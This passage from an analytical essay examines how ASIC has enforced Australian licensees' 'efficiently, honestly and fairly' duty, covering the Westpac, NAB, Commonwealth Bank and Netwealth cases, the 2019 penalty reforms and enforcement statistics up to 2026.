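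Lenders also learned more from the loss than they would have from the settlement. They now knew that they could choose their own method, but had to inquire, verify and assess each customer, and could not make unsuitable loans. If Justice Perram had approved the settlement, Westpac would have paid a record penalty for a practice that the courts later held to be lawful. A negotiated outcome can therefore punish a firm for something the law allows, as well as let it off too lightly.

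Both readings have merit, but ASIC could have tested the law with a better case. A case about a few customers with high, unavoidable expenses that Westpac had never asked about would have presented the issue more clearly than one about a quarter of a million loans. ASIC may not have been able to find such customers, which would be a reason to doubt how much harm the benchmark had done.

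## "Efficiently, honestly and fairly" in court, before and after penalties

In the responsible lending case, ASIC could seek a penalty but lost the argument about what the law meant. Under the fairness duty, it could prove a breach but could not get a penalty until 13 March 2019, when large penalties became available. ASIC has since obtained many findings of breach, but licensees often admitted the breach, so judges have seldom had to decide how far the duty reaches.

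### A breach without a penalty: Westpac and the bank bill rate

The bank bill swap rate is a benchmark interest rate that determines payments on many Australian loans and derivatives. In 2010 it depended on a panel's views of the yields at which prime bank bills, a form of short-term bank debt, were trading each morning. A bank that bought enough bills at the right time could lower their yield and therefore the benchmark. If the bank stood to gain from a lower rate that day, it would be at the expense of the other parties to its contracts.

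ASIC accused Westpac of doing this, and Westpac fought the case at trial. In May 2018 Justice Beach of the Federal Court found that on four days in 2010 Westpac's traders had bought bills mainly to influence the rate. They bought A$3.03 billion of bills on one of those days, 6 December. ASIC proved there was a real chance that the buying would move the market, but not that it probably had, or that Westpac made a practice of it. That was enough for Justice Beach to find that Westpac had acted unconscionably, which the ASIC Act prohibits. He also found that Westpac had breached the fairness duty through the trading and through its inadequate procedures and training.

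ASIC then asked for A$58 million. It counted 58 separate trades on three of the four days, each carrying a maximum penalty of A$1.1 million. Parliament had not yet attached a penalty to unconscionable conduct on the first day. Justice Beach rejected this count in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (No 3)* (2018). ASIC had run its case at trial on the total amount Westpac bought each day, not on individual trades, so he could find only three contraventions. He imposed the maximum for each, A$3.3 million in all, which Westpac earned in under five hours at its 2010 rate of profit. "Clearly this is inadequate, but there we are," he wrote, as quoted in Bright Law's *Westpac BBSW penalty*.

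The whole A$3.3 million penalty was for unconscionable conduct. Justice Beach could declare that Westpac had breached the fairness duty but could not penalise it for the breach. He also used his general powers to order Westpac to train its traders, keep its treasury and trading divisions apart and have an independent expert confirm that it had done so. ASIC could therefore enforce the duty through the courts as well as by acting on a firm's licence. But Westpac paid no penalty for its inadequate systems, the failing that the fairness duty was best suited to address. It had to pay only for fixing them and for a share of ASIC's legal costs.

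Three other banks had settled similar cases. ANZ paid A$50 million, made up of a A$10 million penalty, A$20 million for a consumer protection fund and A$20 million in costs. NAB admitted 12 contraventions, which put its maximum penalty at A$13.2 million. Six of the 12 were single offers to sell bills, two on one day and four on another. The judge accepted that count because NAB and ASIC had agreed on it. ASIC cited the NAB case against Westpac, but the argument failed because Westpac did not agree to count contraventions that way, so a bank that settled could face a higher maximum penalty than one that contested the case and lost.

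### How the duty acquired a penalty

Before Hayne heard any evidence, the ASIC Enforcement Review Taskforce (2017) had proposed civil penalties for a long list of provisions, including the fairness duty. The taskforce, a panel of officials advised by lawyers, academics and a consumer advocate, delivered its report on 18 December 2017, four days after the government set up the royal commission.

The taskforce thought civil penalties suited conduct that was not truly criminal but was serious enough to need a substantial sanction. ASIC wanted them to be widely available so that it could match its response to the breach. The Law Council objected that Parliament should be slow to add penalties without clear evidence that a provision needed one, and that it was not enough for ASIC to find an extra remedy convenient. The taskforce accepted that it should choose provisions carefully, but in Recommendation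 43 it included most of licensees' general duties.

The taskforce left out the duty to comply with the financial services laws. A penalty for breaching that duty would have duplicated the penalties for breaking particular laws, and would also have penalised breaches of laws to which Parliament had chosen not to attach a penalty. The taskforce described the duty as one of the "broader provisions" in the section. The fairness duty is at least as broad, but the taskforce's discussion of licensees' obligations did not consider whether that duty was worded precisely enough to justify penalties. Justice Lee's remarks in the responsible lending appeal show why that question might have been worth considering.

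The Australian Government (2018) accepted Recommendation 43 in April 2018 and introduced a bill that October. Parliament passed it on 18 February 2019, according to *Stronger corporate penalties are here* (Linwood, 2019). The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Strengthening Corporate and Financial Sector Penalties) Act 2019* (Parliament of Australia, 2019) received royal assent on 12 March. It took effect the next day and applies only to breaches from then on.

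The Act also raised the maximum penalties, which for companies had stood at A$1 million under the Corporations Act since 2004. ASIC's *Fines and penalties* gives the new maximum for a company as the greatest of three amounts. If *u* is the value of a penalty unit (the figure that federal law uses to keep fines in line with inflation), *B* is the benefit the company gained or the detriment it avoided, and *T* is its annual turnover, then:

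maximum penalty = the greatest of 50,000 × *u*, 3 × *B*, and 10% of *T* (up to a limit of 2,500,000 × *u*)

A penalty unit was worth A$210 when the law changed. For offences committed since 1 July 2026 it has been worth A$364, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Penalty provisions* (2026). At that value, the fixed amount is A$18.2 million and the limit on the turnover amount is A$910 million. For a company with a turnover of A$2 billion that gains A$10 million from a breach, the three amounts are A$18.2 million, A$30 million and A$200 million, so the maximum is A$200 million. For an individual, the maximum is the greater of 5,000 penalty units, now A$1.82 million, and three times the benefit.

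The turnover amount exceeds the fixed amount for any company with a turnover above A$182 million, and for a very large bank the maximum will nearly always be A$910 million. The taskforce had suggested a limit of one million penalty units, but the Opposition pressed successfully for a higher one. The Australian Financial Markets Association, an industry body, had argued against using turnover at all. It gave the example of a company with a turnover of A$500 million that gained A$1 million, and asked how a judge would know whether the worst such case deserved a penalty of A$3 million or A$50 million. The taskforce replied that judges already took a company's size into account, since a penalty has to be large enough for the company to notice.

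A maximum penalty normally guides a judge because it shows what Parliament thought the worst case deserved. A maximum of A$910 million gives little guidance on what a bank should pay for a faulty fee system. But a lower maximum could force a judge to impose an inadequate penalty, as Justice Beach believed he had done, because the law allowed no more.

### One standard or three?

Judges still disagree about how the duty's three adverbs relate to each other. The usual starting point is *Story v National Companies and Securities Commission*, a 1988 decision of Justice Young in New South Wales on the same phrase. He read the words as a single standard, which lawyers call the compendious reading. A licensee must act "efficiently having regard to the dictates of honesty and fairness", and must likewise act honestly and fairly, in each case having regard to the other two.

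Suppose a lender clearly discloses a harsh fee, has a contractual right to charge it and collects it without error. If the duty contains three separate requirements, ASIC only has to show that the fee is unfair. If the duty is a single standard, a judge has to assess the lender's conduct as a whole, and its openness and competence count in its favour.

The Full Federal Court questioned the single standard on appeal in 2019, in *ASIC v Westpac Securities Administration*. The case was about phone calls in which Westpac companies encouraged customers to move their superannuation to Westpac. Justice O'Bryan had "considerable reservations" about the compendious reading and thought "fairly" should have its ordinary meaning of even-handedness, reasonableness and the absence of injustice. Chief Justice Allsop said that deliberate, carefully planned conduct might breach the duty if it was unfair,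 even if it could not be called dishonest. The law firm HSF Kramer reported that both ASIC and the industry took these remarks as a move towards three separate duties.

Less than six months later, Justice Beach returned to the single standard in *ASIC v AGM Markets*. AGM and two other companies sold derivatives to ordinary investors, and their representatives pressed customers by telephone and email to take particular trading positions. A majority of the appeal judges had not settled the question, so Justice Beach considered himself bound to follow the earlier decisions of single judges unless they were plainly wrong, and he didn't think they were.

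He also limited what "fairly" could mean. He held that a judge must consider the interests of both the licensee and the customer, and should not read one word of the phrase in isolation and in the investor's favour. Otherwise the duty would become a "back door" to an obligation to act in the customer's best interests, which other provisions impose on particular people such as financial advisers. He found dictionary definitions of fairness circular and did not offer his own.

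But his judgment widened the duty in another respect. A licensee can breach it without breaking any other law, because the duty itself creates the obligation. The argument over the three words therefore matters a good deal, since a firm cannot work out what the duty requires just by looking at other rules.

Judges have decided cases without resolving the question. Mallesons' *How the general "efficiently, honestly and fairly" obligation has adapted* (2026), the law firm's survey of the cases, found that courts had been prepared to find a breach where a licensee had in effect failed only on efficiency and fairness. Judges' definitions of the separate words make this easier. "Efficiently" means competently, to the standard the public is entitled to expect. "Honestly" covers conduct that is "morally wrong in the commercial sense" as well as fraud, and a licensee can fall short of it without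 intending to.

This seems a sensible way to deal with the cases so far, most of which involved firms that had taken money they were not owed or failed to run their systems properly. But it leaves the lender with the harsh but lawful fee unsure whether the fee breaches the duty. That lender needs an answer more than a bank that has overcharged customers by mistake, because the lender cannot find one in its own contracts.

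### Reasonable systems, not perfect ones

The opening words of the provision, "do all things necessary to ensure", have received more attention. Two contested cases in November 2022 rejected a literal reading, under which every mistake could be a breach because a firm that had done everything necessary would not have made one.

The first case to reach judgment was against NAB. Between 2007 and 2019 the bank overcharged customers on at least 1,608,575 regular payments, usually because an employee had selected the wrong fee code. The fee was A$1.80 or A$5.30. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v National Australia Bank Limited* (2022), Justice Derrington declared that NAB had acted unconscionably from January 2017 to July 2018, when it knowingly kept overcharging customers without telling them. But he dismissed ASIC's claim under the fairness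 duty, which alleged that NAB needed systems to ensure that no overcharging ever occurred. He thought the duty might well require a bank to prevent systemic overcharging, but that Parliament could hardly have meant to require banking without any human error.

The court found that NAB had acted unconscionably but had not breached its duty to be fair. The two findings can be reconciled because ASIC did not base the alleged breach of the fairness duty on what NAB did once it knew about the overcharging, which was the worst of its conduct. The decision is therefore weak authority for the idea that such conduct satisfies the duty.

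Three weeks later Justice Downes (2022), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, dismissed a similar case in full. The Commonwealth Bank charged a monthly fee of A$4 to A$6 on many accounts but promised to waive it for some customers, such as students, people under 21 and those who deposited enough each month. Between June 2010 and September 2019 it failed to apply the waiver at least seven million times. About 966,000 customers paid roughly A$48 million they did not owe, or about A$50 each. The bank traced the errors to 29 separate incidents, fixed each one after finding it, and paid about A$64 million to customers or, where it could not pay them, to charity.

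ASIC argued that the bank had breached the fairness duty by charging the fees, by keeping systems that could not prevent the errors, and by never carrying out a broad review of why they kept happening. Justice Downes held that the duty concerns the steps a licensee takes to comply before anything goes wrong, so an error does not in itself prove a breach. ASIC had to identify what the bank should have done and show that the bank had not done it.

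ASIC had no expert evidence about the systems and no comparison with other banks. Justice Downes wrote that a failure to apply a waiver does not show what was wrong with a system, or when: "All it tells you is that that there has been a failure." The bank had also changed its systems repeatedly over the nine years, so ASIC could not say that the bank had simply kept using bad ones.

She was impressed by how often the systems worked. The bank correctly waived the fee about 610 million times and wrongly charged it in roughly 1 per cent of the cases where a waiver was due. But it charged the fee about 215 million times, so about one in thirty of those charges was a mistake. ASIC did not prove how much it would have cost to do better or what other banks achieved, so neither rate shows whether the bank performed reasonably.

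ASIC's best argument was that the bank should have carried out a broad review. After a dozen or so incidents, a careful bank might be expected to check whether its other waivers worked, and ASIC's barrister said this would be obvious to a lay person. But one of the bank's executives testified that it was not possible to check every type of waiver, and that the incidents had different causes, most of them some form of human error. ASIC did not challenge this evidence, and made much the same mistake as APRA had in the IOOF case.

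*ASIC v CBA*, a note by Soljo, Campbell and colleagues for the law firm Allens, concluded that courts take a pragmatic view of the duty when a licensee contests a case. It advised licensees to find errors early, correct them and repay customers, and to consider getting an expert's opinion on which precautions are reasonable.

ASIC succeeded in the bank bill case, where it did prove the missing steps. Justice Beach could name the policies and training that Westpac lacked in 2010, partly because Westpac introduced many of them after July 2012. He also identified specific failures in *AGM Markets*, where the companies had not trained their account managers properly, and had neither reviewed a sample of their calls nor monitored their representatives. In both cases the firms had also deliberately treated people badly, which no doubt made it easier to find their precautions inadequate.

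In other cases, courts have held that a licensee remains responsible for any part of a service it outsources. Repaying customers after an error can count as part of the service, so a poor repayment programme may breach the duty. The duty can also apply to a licensee's conduct outside Australia. Mallesons noted that ASIC now uses the duty against failures in activities that only support a financial service, such as cybersecurity.

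### Why so many cases have settled so little

Since 2019 ASIC has had more success with licensees that admitted their breaches than with those that went to trial. The following cases include the main contested decisions already described and some of the most prominent recent ones, but they are not a representative sample.

| Case | Did the firm contest liability? | Result under the fairness duty | Penalty |
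|---|---|---|---|
| Westpac, bank bill rate (2018) | Yes | Breach declared | A$3.3 million, all for unconscionable conduct |
| NAB, payment fees (2022) | Yes | Claim dismissed | None under this duty |
| Commonwealth Bank, account fees (2022) | Yes | Claim dismissed | None |
| AustralianSuper, duplicate accounts (2025) | No | Breach declared | A$27 million |
| ANZ, bond trading and retail banking (2025) | No | Breach declared | A$250 million in total, under several laws |
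| FIIG, cybersecurity (2026) | No | Breach declared | A$2.5 million |
| Netwealth, investment menu (2026) | No | Breach declared | None sought |

AustralianSuper, the country's largest superannuation fund, failed for almost a decade to find and merge duplicate accounts belonging to about 90,000 members. These members kept paying more than one set of fees and insurance premiums, which cost them about A$69 million.

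ANZ's penalties came from a group of cases. In one, summarised by Sprintlaw, ANZ admitted trading unconscionably while managing interest-rate risk around a sale of government bonds, and giving the government's debt agency false figures for its bond turnover. The court declared that weaknesses in ANZ's supervision, training and monitoring had breached its general duties as a licensee. The other cases were about retail customers. Some had asked for help with debts they could not pay and got no reply, and others had not received the savings rate ANZ promised. ASIC (2026) put the number of retail customers affected at almost 65,000. The A$250 million in penalties shows that judges no longer face the limit that constrained Justice Beach in 2018, but because it covers several kinds of breach, it does not show the penalty for breaching the fairness duty alone.

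The judge in a consent case must be satisfied that the agreed facts amount to a breach, but no party argues that they don't. Mallesons pointed out that many of the findings under the fairness duty were made in such cases, and that courts had therefore had "little occasion" to determine its scope.

ASIC twice relied on a series of earlier successes that did not help it against a bank that contested the case. In its case over the Commonwealth Bank's account fees, it cited a 2020 decision in which Justice Beach had said there was "little doubt" that the same bank had breached the same duty. Justice Downes held that the earlier case was "of no assistance". Its facts were different, and the bank had agreed both to the facts and to how the law applied to them, so Justice Beach had not needed to decide the point. Justice Perram had said much the same about the earlier lending cases that ASIC cited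 against Westpac.

The Netwealth case shows why consent cases leave so much unresolved. Netwealth runs an online platform on which members of its superannuation fund choose their own investments. In March 2021 it added two options from a fund called First Guardian, and over the next 21 months 1,303 members put about A$128.5 million into them. Netwealth's staff thought the investments were hard to sell quickly, but Netwealth did not tell members this until December 2022. Members could also put almost all their savings into the two options. First Guardian froze withdrawals in May 2024, with about A$100.6 million of the members' money still invested, and a court put the company that ran it into liquidation the following year.

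Netwealth admitted breaching the fairness duty. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Netwealth Investments Limited*, Justice McEvoy (2026) accepted the parties' statement of facts, their summary of the legal principles and the wording of the declarations they proposed. He drew extensively on their joint submissions in his reasons. He accepted that, among other benefits, other licensees would learn from the declarations what standard they had to meet.

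The Netwealth declarations only partly clarify what the duty requires. According to them, Netwealth did not obtain "sufficient information" about First Guardian or make "sufficient independent enquiries". The agreed facts list checks it did not make, such as reading the documents for the funds in which First Guardian invested, checking a sample of the assets, reviewing how they had been valued and testing how they would perform under stress. A rival platform now knows that making none of these checks is a breach, but not whether it must make all of them, or whether two would be enough for a small fund and five for a large one. If Netwealth had contested the case, it would probably have argued that some of the checks were unnecessary, and the judge would have had to decide.

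Cybersecurity raises the same problem. In February 2026 Justice Derrington (2026), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v FIIG Securities Limited*, approved an agreed penalty against an investment firm that had suffered a cyber attack after failing to maintain adequate defences. FIIG admitted the breaches and had to bring in an expert as part of a compliance programme. Other firms can study what FIIG lacked, but FIIG did not contest how much protection a business of its size must buy.

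A long list of cases can also make the law look more settled than it is. McEvoy cited eight decisions that had endorsed the compendious reading and the accompanying definitions. In some of them, as in Netwealth, the licensee had not disputed the principles. Each new consent case repeats the summary and adds another citation, but nobody has had reason to test it against difficult facts.

Licensees and ASIC both have good reasons to agree on the outcome of a case. On the day ASIC sued, Netwealth gave it an undertaking to compensate investors, and by the judgment eight months later 1,080 of them had received A$100.7 million, the full amount of their remaining capital. ASIC cited the compensation and Netwealth's cooperation as reasons for not seeking a penalty. The Commonwealth Bank case, by contrast, took twenty months and ended with ASIC paying the bank's costs. The High Court has also said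 it is "highly desirable in practice" for judges to accept an appropriate proposal that both sides support.

The new penalties have probably made agreement more attractive. Before March 2019, a bank that contested an alleged breach of the fairness duty risked a declaration and its legal costs. Now it risks a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars, and judges treat cooperation as a reason for leniency. The effect is hard to measure, because licensees also wanted to protect their reputations by avoiding a public trial after the royal commission. The reform made the duty worth enforcing, but if this effect is real, it also reduced the number of firms willing to argue about what the duty means.

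A consent case is still better than the negotiated outcomes Hayne criticised. The firm has to admit that it broke the law, the facts are made public, often in great detail, and a judge can refuse the deal. This may be enough for deterrence, since a bank deciding whether to spend money on its systems will notice what ANZ paid. But a consent case gives much less guidance to firms that want to know the limits of their obligations.

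More trials would not necessarily solve the problem either. In the Commonwealth Bank's trial, Justice Downes ruled that the duty does not require perfection, which few people would have seriously disputed. She did not need to say what a reasonable bank would have done, because ASIC had not proved it. To obtain a useful precedent, ASIC needs an opponent willing to fight, a real disagreement about the standard, and evidence of the particular steps the firm should have taken.

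### Proposals to reword the duty

Parliament could also state the purpose of its rules more clearly. In Recommendation 7.4, Hayne said that financial services legislation should, as far as possible, expressly identify the fundamental norms of behaviour its detailed rules are meant to serve, such as the six he had set out. Australian financial law contains thousands of specific requirements and exceptions, and he thought that people who could see the purpose of a rule would be less inclined to treat it as a technicality to work around.

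The recommendation was about how to organise the law and would not in itself establish how many fee errors by a bank are too many. It might still help a judge decide a borderline case, because a stated purpose gives some guidance on which of two readings to prefer. In *AGM Markets*, Justice Beach already read the fairness duty in light of the general objects of its chapter of the Corporations Act.

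The Australian Law Reform Commission, an independent body that advises the government, took up the idea when the government asked it to simplify financial services law. In an interim report in November 2021, it proposed that Parliament amend the fairness duty by putting "efficiently", "honestly" and "fairly" in separate paragraphs, replacing "efficiently" with "professionally", and adding a note with examples of conduct that is not fair.

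Separate paragraphs would settle the disagreement between Justice O'Bryan and Justice Beach in favour of three duties. A licensee that acted unfairly would be in breach even if it was honest and competent. The change would make ASIC's job easier and the law simpler to read, but it would remove the balance that Justice Beach found in the phrase as a whole, and the provision now carries very large penalties. "Professionally" would better express what judges already take "efficiently" to mean, since most people would understand an efficient bank to be a quick or cheap one.

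The note would do the most to make up for the lack of precedent. Parliament could use it to say, for example, that charging for a service the firm has not provided is unfair, without waiting for a bank to contest the point. But examples are easiest to write for conduct that everyone already condemns. An example showing how thoroughly a platform must investigate a fund before offering it would be much harder to draft, and Parliament would need to know more about the business than it usually does. When Justice McEvoy decided the Netwealth case in August 2026, the duty still had its original wording.

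## What ASIC did from 2019 to 2026

ASIC had promised Hayne that it would change, and its record since then has been mixed. It accepts far fewer enforceable undertakings than it did before the royal commission, and courts have ordered much larger penalties. But the number of civil actions it brought each year hardly changed over the first five, and nobody has shown that financial firms now break the law less often.

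### The Office of Enforcement

In its annual report for 2018–19, ASIC described "Why not litigate?" as an "operational self-discipline" that it had adopted that year. It had also begun to set up the Office of Enforcement that Crennan's review had proposed. Although ASIC had promised to sue more, new civil cases fell from 77 to 55 over the year, and court-ordered penalties fell from A$42.2 million to A$12.7 million. Lawsuits take time to prepare, and ASIC said that its work for the royal commission had affected some of the results.

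The doctrine had a quicker effect on ASIC's use of alternatives to court action. ASIC issued 14 infringement notices, down from 55, and accepted 10 enforceable undertakings, down from 27. Only one of those 10 undertakings came in the first half of 2019 (ASIC 2019). *Aussie watchdog wealth management investigations up by 216%* (Lawther 2019) reported that ASIC's enforcement investigations rose by 20 per cent over the year, and those involving the six largest banks by 51 per cent.

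The government then gave ASIC extra money. ASIC's *Inquiry into Australian Securities and Investments Commission investigation and enforcement* (2024), a submission to the Senate, puts its average enforcement staff at 390 in 2017–18 and 597 in 2020–21. The number had fallen to 517 by 2022–23.

In July 2023 ASIC reorganised again and put its enforcement and compliance work in one group. Before then, some reports of misconduct went first to the supervisors who dealt with the firm. Reports of the worst conduct now go straight to enforcement staff, which fits the separation Hayne recommended. However, senior supervisors still help decide what happens to the other reports.

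### What became of the royal commission's cases

Hayne referred 13 matters to ASIC, which also investigated 32 of the commission's other case studies. ASIC's *Financial Services Royal Commission* lists the results up to December 2023. Of the 45 matters, 18 led to civil cases and six to criminal prosecutions, and ASIC closed the other 21 without further action. By then, courts had ordered about A$176 million in civil penalties. ASIC filed the 18 civil cases, not all of them against large banks, in a little over three years. In the decade before the commission, it had brought only 10 civil proceedings against the major banks.

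The criminal results were modest. Avanteos, a former Commonwealth Bank company, pleaded guilty to 18 charges over defective disclosure documents. It had taken almost A$700,000 in fees from the accounts of 499 dead members, and the court ordered it to pay A$1.7 million. ASIC finished its investigation of AMP's advice business in 2021, but it does not list AMP among the four firms or groups it took to court over fees for no service.

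One prosecution failed because it came too late. In 2021, prosecutors filed 30 charges against the Commonwealth Bank for mis-selling consumer credit insurance between 2011 and 2015, and the bank pleaded guilty. A different court then held that such charges had to begin within three years of the offence, so the case collapsed despite the plea. Hayne had argued that slow negotiation has disadvantages that are easy to overlook, and in this case one was the loss of a conviction.

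The last civil case was against ANZ, which had failed since the mid-1990s to give about 580,000 customers benefits it had promised them, such as lower interest on loans linked to an offset account. ANZ had to repay nearly A$200 million, and in 2022 a court ordered it to pay a A$25 million penalty. That is more than eight times the A$3 million it paid under its 2018 undertaking, but the sum at stake was also much larger. By the calculation used earlier for fees for no service, the penalty would deter only a firm that put its chance of being caught at about 89 per cent or more, compared with 94 per cent for the undertaking. Going to court produced an admission and a public judgment, but by this calculation the penalty was only a slightly stronger deterrent than the undertaking.

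### The end of the slogan

By 2021 ASIC had lost the responsible lending case against Westpac, and the government was worried about the economy. In August the Treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, issued a new Statement of Expectations, which sets out what the government would like an independent agency to do. He asked ASIC to look for ways to support the government's economic goals, including recovery from the pandemic. Such a statement doesn't determine whether ASIC sues a particular firm, but ASIC's leaders can learn from it what ministers will praise or complain about. At about the same time ASIC, under its new chair, Joseph Longo, stopped using "Why not litigate?"

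A matching change in ASIC's work is hard to find. ASIC began 75 civil actions in 2021–22, and courts ordered a then-record A$229.9 million in penalties. But many of those penalties must have come from cases ASIC had started under the "Why not litigate?" slogan, and the number of new actions fell to 62 the following year.

In November 2023 the Labor Treasurer announced that ASIC would get another statement. ASIC's submission of April 2024 reads much like Hayne, though it doesn't repeat his slogan. ASIC wrote that it would take on cases "where the outcome is not guaranteed" and test the law where it was uncertain. But its factors for choosing which reports to pursue include the resources a case would need, compared with its likely impact, and whether another regulatory tool might do, with no presumption in favour of court. ASIC applies these factors when deciding what to investigate, before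 it knows whether it can prove a breach, so they don't directly contradict Hayne's test, but they give officials plenty of reasons to stop before that test applies.

### Cases and penalties since 2016

Activity, severity and compliance are easily confused as measures of enforcement. Activity is how much the regulator does, such as how many cases it files. Severity is how heavily courts punish the firms it sues. Compliance is how far firms obey the law, which enforcement activity and penalties are meant to improve. ASIC publishes a lot about activity and severity.

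The figures below for actions and penalties up to 2022–23 come from ASIC's Senate submission, and the early counts of notices and undertakings come from its 2018–19 annual report. Later figures come from Finance Magnates' *ASIC removes nearly 7000 scam sites as enforcement actions jump 50%*, Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC issues latest annual report* (2025), ASIC (2026) and ASIC's *Summary of enforcement outcomes* for January to June 2025 and July to December 2025. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

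| Year to June | Civil actions, counted by defendant | Civil proceedings filed | Penalties ordered (A$ million) | Infringement notices | Undertakings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 112 | – | 5.3 | – | – |
| 2017–18 | 77 | – | 42.2 | 55 | 27 |
| 2018–19 | 55 | – | 12.7 | 14 | 10 |
| 2019–20 | 50 | – | 24.9 | – | – |
| 2020–21 | 83 | – | 189.4 | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 75 | – | 229.9 | – | – |
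| 2022–23 | 62 | 26 | 185.4 | – | – |
| 2023–24 | – | – | 90.8 | – | – |
| 2024–25 | 195 | 38 | 104.1 | 16 | 1 (January to June) |
| 2025–26 | – | 32 | 830 | 22 (July to December) | 5 (July to December) |

The first two columns of numbers count different things. In 2022–23 ASIC filed 26 proceedings against 62 defendants, which its older series records as 62 actions. In 2024–25 it filed 38 proceedings against 195 defendants. The number of proceedings rose by almost half between those years, but comparing the 62 actions with the 38 proceedings would wrongly suggest that litigation fell by more than a third.

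On the older count, ASIC began an average of 65 civil actions a year in both the seven years to June 2018 and the five years after. The doctrine therefore did not make ASIC sue more defendants, even though ASIC had many more enforcement staff. But the count gives a case against a two-person company the same weight as one against ANZ, and ASIC told the Senate that court work was taking up a growing share of its enforcement resources.

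The penalties ordered by courts changed far more, from about A$71 million in the seven years to June 2018 to A$605 million in the three years from July 2020. Parliament's increase in the maximum penalties explains part of the rise, but the new maximums apply only to conduct after 13 March 2019, and cases take years to reach judgment. The A$57.5 million penalty against the NAB trustees, about 30 per cent of the total for 2020–21, was for conduct before that date. ASIC's choice of larger defendants and more serious cases must therefore explain some of the early rise.

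Undertakings have remained uncommon, which is perhaps the doctrine's most lasting effect. Infringement notices have partly returned. ASIC issued 22 in the second half of 2025, compared with five in the first half of 2019, and they are no longer always small. In September 2024 Macquarie Bank received a penalty of A$4.995 million for failing to stop suspicious orders on the electricity futures market, according to ASIC's *Annual performance statements* (2025). The Markets Disciplinary Panel, which deals with breaches of market rules outside court, imposed the penalty. It appears to make up most of the A$5.6 million in notices for that year. The penalty is more than a hundred times what AAI paid, so it is harder to dismiss as a trivial cost, but Hayne thought notices were rarely suitable for large corporations such as Macquarie.

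### The record year

The A$830 million that courts ordered in 2025–26 was more than three times the previous record. A$300.2 million of it, or 36 per cent, came from one case over misconduct at the collapsed Union Standard group. Union Standard offered contracts for difference, which let customers bet on the price of something, such as a currency, without owning it, and customers can lose money very quickly. Another A$250 million came from the group of cases against ANZ. Without these, the total would have been about A$280 million, still higher than in any earlier year.

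ASIC's figure is for penalties ordered, some of which may never be paid. ANZ can pay A$250 million, but the state will probably collect little of the A$300.2 million, because a failed broker can pay only from its remaining assets, which its customers and other creditors also claim.

That matters for deterrence as well as for the budget. In the inequality *p* × *S* > *G*, the sanction *S* can't be larger than what the firm has left to lose. If a broker has A$10 million in assets, a penalty of A$300 million threatens it no more than one of A$10 million would. Its owners may have taken their profits out long before the judgment. The order might still deter a solvent broker with a business to protect, but bans, personal penalties and prison are likely to matter more to the people behind a firm like Union Standard.

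Penalties also lag behind new cases. ASIC filed 23 civil proceedings between July and December 2025 and only nine between January and June 2026. Yet courts ordered more in penalties in the second period, A$480 million, because they were deciding cases that ASIC had mostly begun long before.

ASIC also reported that its work was returning A$644 million to customers and investors. Most of this came from agreements. In its update on the second half of 2025, ASIC (2026) attributed A$161 million to banks that agreed to refund fees to customers on low incomes after a review. Macquarie and Netwealth undertook to repay more than A$420 million to people who had put their retirement savings into two failed funds, Shield and First Guardian. Both companies also admitted breaking the law, so these deals were closer to what Hayne had wanted than the 2018 undertakings were. The deals took a lot of work,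 with nearly 50 ASIC staff investigating the two funds.

### The Senate inquiry

On 3 July 2024 the Senate economics references committee, led by the opposition senator Andrew Bragg, reported on its 20-month inquiry into how ASIC investigates misconduct and enforces the law (Dew, 2024, *What does Bragg's final ASIC inquiry report recommend?*). Although penalties had risen, the committee concluded that corporate law "is underenforced in Australia" (Parliament of Australia, *Executive summary*). It found that ASIC took no further action on most reports of misconduct, that civil penalties were often out of proportion to the offending, and that outsiders could hardly scrutinise ASIC's decisions.

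Some of the committee's evidence was weak. Its chapter on enforcement, Parliament of Australia's *Enforcement outcomes and dispute resolution*, noted that ASIC received 17,503 reports of misconduct in 2022–23, while only 32 people faced criminal charges as a result of ASIC's work that year. But a report is only an allegation, several may concern the same firm, and most of ASIC's big cases are civil. ASIC replied that it had referred 14 per cent of the reports for further action and that its job was not to resolve individual complaints. It also compared the 134 investigations it had begun in a year with the figures for nine foreign regulators, most of which had begun between 14 and 136. This comparison was not very demanding, because the nine included the regulators of Gibraltar and Jamaica but not those of Britain or the United States, which as far as ASIC knew did not publish such figures.

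The committee had better evidence on delay. In 2022–23 ASIC took an average of five years to investigate misconduct and get a court decision, 16 months longer than the year before. Its referrals to the federal prosecutor had also fallen by 52 per cent since 2018–19. Hayne had particularly wanted a court to consider whether charging dead clients was a crime, so the decline in referrals counts seriously against the new approach.

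Allan Fels, a former head of the competition and consumer regulator, told the senators that ASIC should stop asking which cases offered the best return on its budget. He thought it should go to court when a firm has seriously broken the law, and cut back only on lesser matters. This is close to Hayne's position, though Fels allowed less room for settlement. He also said that companies "don't fight that hard over civil penalties" because they regard the penalties as a cost of doing business. That is consistent with the cases under the fairness duty, in which many licensees have admitted their breaches and agreed on a penalty.

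The Law Council and the Australian Institute of Company Directors disagreed with Fels and defended undertakings. The directors' institute repeated the warning that a blunt approach would discourage firms from reporting their own breaches. Neither side had much new evidence about which approach made firms behave better.

The committee made 11 recommendations. According to *Inquiry recommends splitting up corporate watchdog but changes unlikely any time soon*, it wanted the government to break up ASIC and the resulting agencies to put litigation first for serious breaches. It also proposed a public register of the civil or criminal action taken on reports of misconduct. Bragg doubted that the government would adopt the recommendations before the next election. He was right about the break-up, the most radical of them, since ASIC was still a single agency in September 2026. The Senate's evidence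 about delay does not clearly resolve Hayne's worry about disruption, because two new agencies would have needed time to become competent.

### Has misconduct fallen?

Neither the number of cases nor the size of penalties can answer this question. If *M* is the number of breaches, *d* the share that ASIC detects and *e* the share of those that it takes to court, then

cases = *M* × *d* × *e*

A record number of ASIC court cases in a year is consistent with better behaviour, worse behaviour or no change, because the number also depends on what share of breaches ASIC detects and takes to court. Suppose firms commit 100 breaches, and ASIC detects 20 per cent and takes half of those to court. It brings 10 cases. If breaches fall to 50 and ASIC detects 40 per cent, it still brings 10 cases. If breaches rise to 200 and ASIC detects 10 per cent, it again brings 10.

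ASIC accepts much of this. It told the Senate that figures on its investigations and cases do not "measure our regulatory impact". It has since introduced new performance measures, which it will first use in its 2025–26 annual report.

Public complaints are not a good substitute. Martin (2026), in *ASIC misconduct data*, counted 9,807 reports of misconduct in the first half of 2026, a rate about 12 per cent higher than in 2022–23. But scams were a leading concern, and court action against ANZ is unlikely to deter criminals who run fake investment websites. People may also complain more because they think ASIC will act.

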